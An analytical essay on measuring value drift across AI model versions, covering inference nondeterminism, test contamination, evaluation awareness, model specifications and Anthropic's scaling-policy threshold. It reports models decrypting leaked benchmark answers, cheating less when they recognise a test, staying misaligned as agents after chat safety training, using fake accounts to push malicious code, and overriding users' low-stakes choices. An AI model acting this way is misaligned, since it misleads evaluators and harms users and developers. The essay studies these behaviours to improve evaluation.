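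Both kinds of drift happen. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in its changelog. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. The clearest single change in the audit was in a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, whose elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. The rise was still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but Facchini repeated the run only once, so he can't say whether it was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

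This is a new way for a baseline to shift when researchers compare models against a fixed reference. Suppose a researcher had chosen GPT-4.1 in 2025 as the standard for measuring later models and had used the same model name every time. The standard would have changed even if the researcher had remembered everything and kept the test the same.

A bias can also persist in a model's successor but take a different form. All 16 runs on the original pitch showed an advantage for elite universities. When DeepSeek's old model invested, it gave elite founders about €30,000 more, while its successor gave them only about €9,000 more. However, the gap in how often the two groups received any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33, and the total gap more than doubled. An auditor who reran only the old measure on the new model would have recorded a smaller bias.

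These findings come from one kind of decision, and Facchini formed most of the hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. Only OpenAI's old and new models ran on the same day, so the other comparisons mix a change of model with a year of other changes.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Even someone who has the weights may not be able to reproduce the old behaviour exactly. A language model produces each token (a word or part of a word) through billions of additions and multiplications, and the computer rounds the results. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it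 rounds to 101.

According to *DiFR* (2025), the order of the calculations often depends on how many requests the server is processing together, and therefore on how busy it is. The type of chip and the software also matter. The resulting differences are tiny, but sometimes they decide between two candidate tokens that are almost equally likely. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token, so the rest of the answer can differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that this happens even when researchers set the model to always choose the most likely token.

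Someone who controls the whole set-up can mostly prevent differences between repeated runs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that runs matched to the last bit when the researchers fixed the type of chip, the software versions, the number format and the way they split the model across chips, except for some models whose weights had been compressed into whole numbers. So an exact rerun is possible, but the developer has to keep a working computer of the right type along with the weights.

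When the set-up does change, scores can change a lot. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on four standard tests using six inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate text. They kept the weights, prompts, settings and chip the same. In the worst case, a model scored 78.5% on a set of school maths problems with one engine and 61.9% with another.

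Most of the gaps were smaller. The median difference between the best and worst engine was about 3.3 points across the 20 combinations of model and test in their results, though seven differences exceeded 5 points. On a test of whether users could trick a model into harmful answers, one model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 points depending on the engine, more than the average change of 8.0 points that Fan and colleagues found between successive generations of model. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a spread across engines for a single model and the second is an average of many steps between generations. Still, a developer that ran the old version on old software and the new version on new software could mistake a difference between engines for value drift.

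Some of these differences come from default settings, and others from the rounding described above. Researchers can correct the settings only if they know which engine produced the original score. Pape and colleagues analysed about 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that few included this information. Some engines may also no longer be maintained, since 44 of the 200 identified in the study had gone six months without an update to their main code.

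Outsiders who pay a company to run a model usually can't control any of this. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, and found that their scores on a mathematics test differed by up to 9.5 points.

Deliberate settings can matter even more than accidental ones. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of a small model on medical advice, with a different share of subtly harmful advice for each copy. The model normally reasons in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest and harmful requests looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice had been harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Measurements of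 the model's internal activity showed a steady change in both settings.

Old models often can't reason in this way, and Facchini couldn't switch off reasoning in Google's newer models. Facchini also couldn't match temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, because Claude Fable 5.1 no longer accepts it. Old and new models therefore can't always be run with identical settings.

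### METR's attempt to remeasure the past

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It had expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software, so the old estimates no longer matched the new ones.

METR gives three reasons for leaving out the others. Some were no longer publicly available. Some, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The rest had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR doesn't say how many fell into each group, so it isn't clear how many were excluded because they had been retired. GPT-2's weights have been public since 2019, so access isn't always the obstacle. METR measures how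 well a model works as an agent, so a model that predates agents can be tested only if someone builds special software for it, and the result then partly reflects that software.

METR ran GPT-4-32k and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before their provider withdrew the models, but it had to use the old software.

When METR remeasured earlier models, its horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The horizon's estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes these changes mostly to the new selection of tasks, and the new estimates generally lie within the wide margins of error of the old ones. But if METR had added new models to the old series without remeasuring, it would have compared scores from two different tests. For models before 2023, it had to carry over the old estimates.

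METR also tested the software change separately by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. Similarly, when marine surveys replace a research ship, they have the old and new ships fish side by side for a time. Such overlap is possible only while the old equipment still works.

### Models that have seen the test

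Publishing a survey's methods has no effect on the fish stock, but publishing a test can affect AI models later tested with it, because their training text can include its questions and answers. An old model can't have trained on a test published after its training ended, but its successor may have. The successor may then do better for reasons unrelated to how it behaves in general.

In March 2026, METR checked whether training on its public tasks had skewed its estimates of models' time horizons. About 15% of its tasks are public, with a request that nobody train on them. When METR recalculated each model's time horizon using only the private tasks, most estimates changed by no more than 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

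This looks like evidence that Opus 4.6 had trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't. Nearly all of the difference came from a few tasks that involve making a piece of AI research code work better. Opus 4.6 is good at such tasks, and METR's analyst suspected that the gap mainly reflected how much a few tasks can change a result. Either way, a comparison between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor would have depended heavily on whether it included the public tasks.

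Models can also find answers during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Answers to it had leaked into papers and other web pages. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Keeping questions secret is only a partial defence, because a developer may train a model on the same kind of situation without using the exact questions. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat in training and had become more generally misaligned. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A chat test comparing it with an older version that lacked this safety training would have made the newer version look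 safer and missed the situations where it was not.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If newer models are better at detecting tests, the same test will measure something different in each generation.

Newer models do seem to be better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. It scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 across three models, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 across two. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but the lowest score came from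 a smaller model, so size may account for some of the rise.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unasked and act on it. Anthropic has looked for the latter in its models' internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped something it did. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, so readers can't correct for it.

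A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat. In half of the experiment, an extra line at the start told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. (Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has stronger safeguards against misuse, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.)

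| Share of attempts in which the model cheated | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, the new version cheated 23 percentage points less often than the old one. With the line, it cheated 46 points less often, so a tester who made the situation obvious would have seen twice as much improvement. peralice did the work in a couple of days on one artificial task and calls the result very tentative.

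Other evidence is less clear. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found that three open models behaved unsafely less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, behaved unsafely 24% of the time when it mentioned this and 39% when it didn't. But the models may have mentioned tests more often in situations where it was easier to behave well, and the researchers found no systematic effect of this suspicion on what the models did. In one case, a model wrote that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then went ahead with the hazardous task. Kaplan also found just as much drift on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

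This uncertainty has already affected comparisons between versions. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often.

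### What a fair comparison requires

Developers first need to check that the old model behaves as it did before, which they can do by giving it prompts from its own archived transcripts. If they have preserved the entire set-up and recorded any random choices, its new answers should match the old ones word for word. Otherwise, it should at least refuse, flatter or cheat about as often as it used to. A model that fails this check can't stand in for the version that people used.

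Both models should then run at the same time, on the same machines and software. Facchini recommends switching back and forth between models instead of finishing one before starting the other, so that any change in the service affects both. Where the models can't share the same settings, it makes sense to run two comparisons, one with each model set up as its users had it and one with the settings as close as possible. The first shows how users' experience has changed, and the second comes nearer to showing how the weights have changed. For models that can reason before answering, Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off.

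The test needs new questions, written after the newer model finished training and kept private. Some old questions are also worth including, to connect the results with earlier scores. Reruns have an advantage over archived scores because a developer can write a test today that neither model has seen.

Both models should get the same questions, because this makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose the old model flatters the user in 100 out of 1,000 situations and the new one in 120. If each model faced a different 1,000 situations, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90 + 1,000 × 0.12 × 0.88), so a rise of 20 would be weak evidence of a real change. If they instead faced the same 1,000, they might both flatter the user in 90, the old model alone in 10, and the new model alone in 30. The models would then differ in only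 40 situations, and the typical chance difference would fall to about 6 (roughly the square root of 40). A rise of 20 would be more than three times what chance would usually produce.

That calculation leaves out other sources of noise, so the developer should also compare the old model with itself. Kaplan calls this a null test, and it serves the same purpose as Lenski's contest between marked and unmarked ancestors. Two sets of answers from the same model should not really differ, so any gap between them shows how large a change must be to be meaningful. Kaplan also asks anyone who reports "no change" to state how large a change the test could have missed.

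The same judge should score both sets of answers together, without knowing which model wrote which. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases then largely cancel out, unless the judge can't see any of the change.

The condition on test recognition is the hardest to meet, because nobody knows how to make a test that the newest models can't tell from real use. Developers can measure how often each version recognises the test, and can repeat the comparison with more and less obvious signs of testing, as peralice did. If the gap between old and new depends on those signs, they should report it as a range. People who hold the weights can also change how a model responds to being tested. Kaplan describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.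 An outsider who can only query a model through a company's service can't do this, even if the company has kept every version.

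## Does a written specification keep the standard fixed?

Fisheries scientists had no document from 1880 specifying how many cod the sea should hold, so each generation judged what was normal by the fish it found. AI developers can write down how a model should behave before anyone gets used to how it actually behaves. A new reviewer who finds flattery in 26 of 100 answers can then check whether the specification allows any flattery, instead of comparing the rate with the previous version's.

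OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec in dated versions. It has also placed the text in the public domain and put the source in a public GitHub repository, where readers can see which lines changed between versions. A reader in 2040 should be able to find out exactly what OpenAI asked of its models in 2026.

A written standard can still change. Developers revise their specifications, and people can come to read the same words differently. The text also leaves some cases unsettled.

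### Revisions that anyone can look up

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and a fifth followed on October 29. The September 2025 revision changed which instructions take precedence when they conflict. OpenAI wrote that the top level of authority had been "renamed from Platform to Root and elevated above System", which had previously ranked equally with Platform. The change clarified which parts of the Model Spec nothing in a conversation could override.

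Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one reason was that Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. The new text also sets firmer limits on dangerous behaviour. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) highlights the requirement that Claude not "kill or disempower" humanity and describes the earlier versions as softer guidelines.

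Line-by-line comparison works well on OpenAI's September change but badly on Anthropic's rewrite, because its two versions, a list of instructions and a document organized differently, have few lines in common. To compare them, a reader has to work out what each would require in particular cases.

The number of changed lines can also be a poor measure of how much the standard has changed. In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI replaced "the assistant" with "GPT" throughout, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements. That changed many lines but probably altered little about what the model should do. The same revision dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, so anyone who had built an evaluation on that guidance no longer had a written rule to support it. The change from Platform to Root took only a few words to describe,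 but it altered the order of authority for the whole document.

OpenAI also reorganised the October text around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a guide for situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

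That may well be right, but it compares each version only with the one before. Comparing the latest version with the first is much easier for a text than for a model, because anyone can read the two side by side without old weights, old software or the developer's permission.

Revisions also complicate compliance scores. Suppose a developer reports each year how often its newest model complies with its current specification, and the figure is 90% in both 2025 and 2027. The steady figure could conceal all of this:

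| | Judged by the 2025 text | Judged by the 2027 text |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 90% | 84% |
| 2027 model | 78% | 90% |

The newer model is 12 points worse by the 2025 standard and 6 points better by the 2027 standard. The developer published only the two 90% figures, each of which compares a model with the text of its own year, so they can't be used to separate a change in the model from a change in the text. Even when the change in behaviour is known, somebody still has to decide whether the 2027 text is the better standard.

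### The same words, read differently

The wording of a law can stay the same while its interpretation changes. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court's main opinion held that those words must take their meaning from "evolving standards of decency". Other judges and scholars reject that approach and interpret the words as they were understood when the amendment was adopted. A developer that writes "safe" or "harmful" in a specification faces the same choice about how later readers should interpret the word.

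The word "safe" has already acquired a wider meaning. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) borrows the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of words to do with harm. One of his examples is "bullying", which researchers in the 1970s used for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. Haslam calls it vertical creep when a word extends to milder behaviour, as "bullying" later did to unintentional or one-off acts. He calls it horizontal creep when a word extends to different kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online.

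Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind the standards for cars and industrial equipment, which commonly treats a system as safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that people who discuss AI safety now often include new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and the risk of human extinction. These discussions also often include effects on mental wellbeing, which are milder than the injuries and severe trauma that safety engineers traditionally worried about. Fearnley and Habli think the technology itself drove much of this expansion, since older machines could not hold a conversation with a lonely person or reach hundreds of millions of people at once.

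They don't judge whether the wider meaning is an improvement. Logically, widening makes a standard harder to meet, whereas a fishery's shifting baseline makes the standard easier to meet. If "safe" used to mean free of unacceptable physical risk and now means free of unacceptable physical and psychological risk, every system that passes the new test would also have passed the old one.

A wider meaning can still weaken protection in practice, for instance when a developer combines results for all the harms it covers into a single score. Suppose a model fails 10 of 100 tests for severe harm, so it passes 90%. The developer then adds 300 tests for milder harms, and the model fails 3 of them. Its overall pass rate rises to 97%. If its severe failures then double to 20, the overall rate is 94%, still above the original 90%. Separate scores for each kind of harm would prevent this. Critics of concept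 creep similarly worry that stretching a word to cover mild cases makes the severe ones seem trivial.

"Unacceptable" is the more dangerous word in the engineers' definition. Fearnley and Habli note that no universal standard sets how much risk is acceptable, and that engineers decide partly by looking at existing good practice. If practice slips a little each year and each year's engineers judge by the practice around them, the accepted risk will rise by Pauly's mechanism even though the written definition stays the same. Fearnley and Habli document a widening in AI, but nothing in their paper shows this kind of loosening.

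The paper also offers only indirect evidence. It compares the definition used in one field with the way people talk in another, and it acknowledges that some of the difference comes from the change of field rather than the passage of time. It did not follow a group of people reading the same specification in different years. But it shows that the meaning of a central word is unstable, which makes it plausible that readers of a fixed text would drift.

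Developers can also widen a standard openly. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a section discouraging language that could increase isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Anyone can find the date of that change. OpenAI could have had much the same effect without changing the published text, by telling the people or models who score its evaluations to interpret "self-harm" more broadly.

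### Cases the text never settled

A specification may also leave some cases undecided. Suppose it requires a model to respect users' choices and protect their health, without ranking the two, and a healthy adult asks for a ten-day fasting plan. One version of the model writes the plan with a warning, and the next version declines. Each response arguably complies, so a compliance test would pass both versions even though the way the model weighs freedom against health has changed.

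Such gaps are common. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios, each forcing a choice between values that are hard to satisfy together, and measured how far the answers of 12 leading models of the time diverged. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly as in the others. Some connection is expected, because when models give opposite answers and the specification allows only one, at least some of them must violate it. But the researchers also traced disagreements to faults in the specifications, including contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a poor one.

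The researchers then asked three AI judges whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If the judges had only two verdicts and used them equally often, a kappa of 0.42 would mean that two judges agreed on about 71% of answers on average (0.50 + 0.42 × 0.50), compared with 50% by chance. So a developer could raise or lower its compliance figures by changing judges, without changing the model or the specification.

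These scenarios were designed to be hard, so the results don't show how often ordinary conversations fall into a gap. The judges may also have disagreed because some of them judged poorly, rather than because the text was unclear. The study was done at one time, so it doesn't show any drift, but it does show how much room there is for drift that a compliance test would miss. In the study, models from different developers ranked values in systematically different ways even when their training had similar aims, which suggests that where the text gives no guidance, something else in a model's training determines the ranking.

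The legal system has several ways to handle ambiguous statutes. Judges use canons of interpretation, rules of thumb such as preferring a specific provision to a general one. Higher courts correct lower ones, and agencies issue detailed regulations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the methods developers use to train models on written rules have no equivalent, either when people draft the rules or when a model applies them.

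The researchers tested two substitutes on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They gave AI interpreters instructions modelled on legal canons, to limit the readings each could adopt. Separately, they had a system rewrite ambiguous rules until the interpreters agreed more often, much as an agency might refine a regulation. Both methods made verdicts more consistent, which the researchers describe as initial promise.

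Consistency is useful, but a panel that agrees on a rule's meaning today may agree on a different meaning in five years. Rewriting a rule for clarity also means choosing among its possible meanings. If half the interpreters think "harmful advice" includes advice that would only embarrass someone, replacing the phrase with "advice likely to cause injury" will produce more agreement but also narrow the standard. A developer that adopts the clearer rule should record the change as a revision to its specification.

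OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) recommends consulting the Spec's preamble when it isn't clear how a rule applies, much as courts consult a statute's stated purpose. Worked examples could also help, but Mowshowitz complains that in many of those added in the October revision, several considerations all support the same answer, so they don't teach a reader or a model how to handle difficult cases.

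The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in an article quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, points out that Anthropic's constitution refers to further guidelines from the company but describes them only briefly and abstractly. He finds it unclear what those guidelines draw on or which of them takes priority. Anthropic could therefore change what it asks of Claude in medical conversations, for example, by changing a guideline, and a comparison of successive constitutions would not show the change. Shany adds that the constitution does not address some hard questions, such as what Claude should do when loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with building public trust in information.

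### How Anthropic decided that it had met a threshold

Specifications are full of broad terms, so a numerical rule might seem steadier. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, includes such a rule in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can meet this threshold. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for its models to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI.

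The second route requires Anthropic to compare the pace with both the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant AI contributions and the progress it would expect without them. Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The company need only "observe or expect" the doubling.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the previous version, eight days earlier, it had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy it was applying had been in force since July.

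METR published its own findings on November 5, after 11 weeks of work that included internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

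Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the redacted material, read the public report alongside the policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. So within a few months, people applying the same rule to overlapping evidence reached all of these verdicts:

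| Who judged, and when | What they considered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Progress up to mid-July | Speed-up of less than 2 |
| METR, November 5 | Progress up to mid-July | Plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold |
| Cotra, November 6 | METR's public report on October | Apparently crossed |
| Anthropic, November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 alone | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
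| Anthropic, November 10 | Overall pace and expected future models | Met |

Not all of these conflict. As Zinner points out, Anthropic can consistently say that one model falls short of the threshold and that its research as a whole is heading past it. The dispute over July is even narrower. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, within 2% of the threshold, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the company had not yet crossed it.

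The number 2 was the only part of the rule that needed no interpretation. People still had to decide what counts as progress, since METR's evidence came largely from tasks with clear right answers and the policy concerns capabilities in general. They also had to choose the baseline. Suppose models now improve at 1.97 times the pace of some earlier period, but AI had already sped up progress in that earlier period by 5%. The speed-up over the pace without any AI help is then 1.97 × 1.05, or about 2.07, which is above the threshold of 2, while 1.97 is below it. As researchers come to think of AI assistance as an ordinary part of the job, they could easily choose a baseline that already includes it.

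The word "expect" leaves the most room for judgment, but there is a good reason to include it. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would act late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than observations. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models were also among the material METR could not publish.

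In this case, the flexible wording led Anthropic to act cautiously and declare the threshold met sooner than it would have from observation alone. More optimistic managers could have used the same wording to wait. The timing matters because at this threshold the company plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from insiders, including its own models, and carry out systematic alignment assessments.

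### What writing makes possible

The best reply is that people can at least see a written standard change and argue about it, which nobody could do with a fisheries scientist's private sense of a healthy catch. Zinner compared the three versions of Anthropic's prospectus and found other changes besides the new verdict. On October 26, the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so an outsider who hadn't compared the filings could easily have missed the decision.

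Writing also gives critics something definite to challenge. METR disputed the reasoning in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and later published an updated review. It said it expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines the update anticipated. METR released both versions of its review with an appendix on how they differed, so later readers can see what Anthropic argued, what METR objected to and what changed as a result.

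This protection depends on someone reading the specification. OpenAI has stopped promising a blog post for every update to the Model Spec, and Mowshowitz described his long commentary on the October changes as optional for most people.

A written specification gives much weaker protection against changes in interpretation, which don't show up in the text. Courts partly solve this by publishing their decisions with reasons, so a lawyer can trace when judges began to read a phrase differently. AI developers could likewise publish a set of decided cases with each specification, including the situation, the model's answer, the verdict and the reason for it. OpenAI has already released some of the prompts it uses to test models against the Model Spec, but a prompt alone doesn't record which answers people found acceptable at the time. If the verdicts were published too, a developer could have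 new reviewers decide the old cases without seeing the original decisions, then count how many verdicts differ.

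## Is the earliest version the right reference point?

Pauly could assume that a sea with more fish was in better condition, but the first version of an AI model wasn't necessarily better than later ones. It may have been more gullible, or easier to trick into helping a criminal, and developers train new versions partly to remove such faults. A large difference from the first version could therefore mean damage, repair or both.

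The safety scores that Fan and colleagues audited fell about as often as they rose. Two other studies from 2026 of different traits found more consistent trends, one apparently welcome and the other more doubtful.

### Fewer faults

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on 18 traits. For 14 of the traits, one end of the scale counts as a fault, such as overconfidence, deferring to people in authority, or presenting two sides as equal when the evidence favours one. The other four are leanings on contested subjects such as economic inequality, where Bosnjakovic treats no position as correct.

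Each test item was a short passage with blanks for the model to fill from a list of options. Only one blank was scored, and its five options ranged from 1 to 5 on the trait. The other blanks were meant to disguise what the item measured, though Bosnjakovic found no evidence that they affected the scores. AI models wrote the items, and AI judges discarded the poor ones.

Newer generations mostly showed less of the faults:

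| Older and newer model | Traits on which the newer model scored lower |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Grok 3 Mini and Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |
| Total | 26 of 30 |

Changes within a generation showed no such pattern, with lower scores in 12 of 22 comparisons.

If the 30 comparisons were independent coin tosses, 26 or more would come out lower about three times in 100,000. But they come from only four pairs of models, and several of the traits are forms of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or defer. If all the traits in a pair rose or fell together, the comparisons would amount to four coin tosses, which would all come out lower one time in 16. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between those figures.

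The count also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one. Bosnjakovic reports both Claude models' scores on four of the traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. The newer model scored 0.22 points lower on deference to authority, but only 0.04 to 0.06 lower on the other three. Bosnjakovic ran each test once, so the results don't show how much the scores vary between runs. Some pairs also included models of different classes, and Bosnjakovic hasn't shown that the scores predict how a model behaves outside the test.

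### Less deference to users' choices

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares how successive models in six families ranked safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. "Autonomy" here means the user's autonomy, although in discussions of AI the word often means a model acting without human control. In one scenario, a user with little in savings asks for a resignation letter after a bad day at work. Writing it as requested counts as choosing autonomy, and first talking through the user's finances counts as choosing helpfulness. None of the scenarios concerns freedom for the model, so the results don't show whether models are becoming more independent.

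There were ten scenarios, one for each pair of the five values. Each model got every scenario in 21 wordings, and each wording twice, with the options swapped the second time. An answer counted only if the model made the same choice both times. A value's weight is its share of the choices that counted, so the weights add up to 1.

Between the oldest and newest models, the weight on autonomy fell in five of the six families, with xAI's Grok as the exception. Equity rose in the same five, and safety rose in four. Some of the steepest falls in autonomy came in two low-stakes scenarios, the resignation letter and a satirical sketch that relies on stereotypes of men. In these two scenarios, DeepSeek's older model did what the user asked in 18 of 27 counted answers, and its newer model did so in 1 of 35.

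Mitic and colleagues argue that the decline in autonomy choices can't be safety training working as intended, because it is concentrated where safety isn't at stake. In the two high-stakes scenarios, about a powerful drone and a cancer patient abandoning chemotherapy, the average share of autonomy choices hardly changed. But that average combines a fall of 35 percentage points for Gemini with a rise of 41 for Grok. Without Grok, the share fell by 9 points in the high-stakes scenarios and 27 in the low-stakes ones, so the contrast remains but is smaller.

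Four scenarios are a small basis for judging a model's respect for users' choices. Because the weights must add up to 1, a fall in the weight on autonomy may also reflect a stronger preference for whatever the scenario set against it. When Mitic and colleagues randomly shuffled the order of versions within each family, trends as consistent as the real ones appeared 1.3% of the time. That test counts families with more versions more heavily. When all six families counted equally, the figure was 18%.

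Both studies include models from OpenAI and Google, and both companies' newer models had fewer of the faults Bosnjakovic studied and deferred less to users' choices. These could partly be the same change. Training a model to stop agreeing with everything users say may also make it less willing to write a rash resignation letter without comment. Neither study tested this, but the possibility would make a single measure of distance from the first version hard to interpret.

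The choice of early version matters too. Mitic and colleagues' figures for Claude Opus 4.6 give different answers depending on the starting point:

| Claude Opus 4.6 compared with | Change in weight on safety | Change in weight on user autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest Claude tested | −0.092 | −0.008 |
| An early Claude Opus | +0.040 | −0.065 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.017 | +0.084 |

The typical measurement error is about 0.035, so some of these changes could be noise. Even so, someone could start from the early Opus to argue that Claude had become less respectful of users' choices, or from Opus 4.1 to argue that it had become more respectful.

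### Which past to restore

Restoration ecologists have a similar dispute. McNellie, Oliver and colleagues (2020), in *Reference state and benchmark concepts for better biodiversity conservation in contemporary ecosystems*, distinguish four versions of the past that conservationists use as a reference. The earliest is the land before people arrived. The next two are the land as Indigenous people managed it before colonisation, and the land before industry and other intensive human activity. The fourth is a reconstruction from the least disturbed places that remain.

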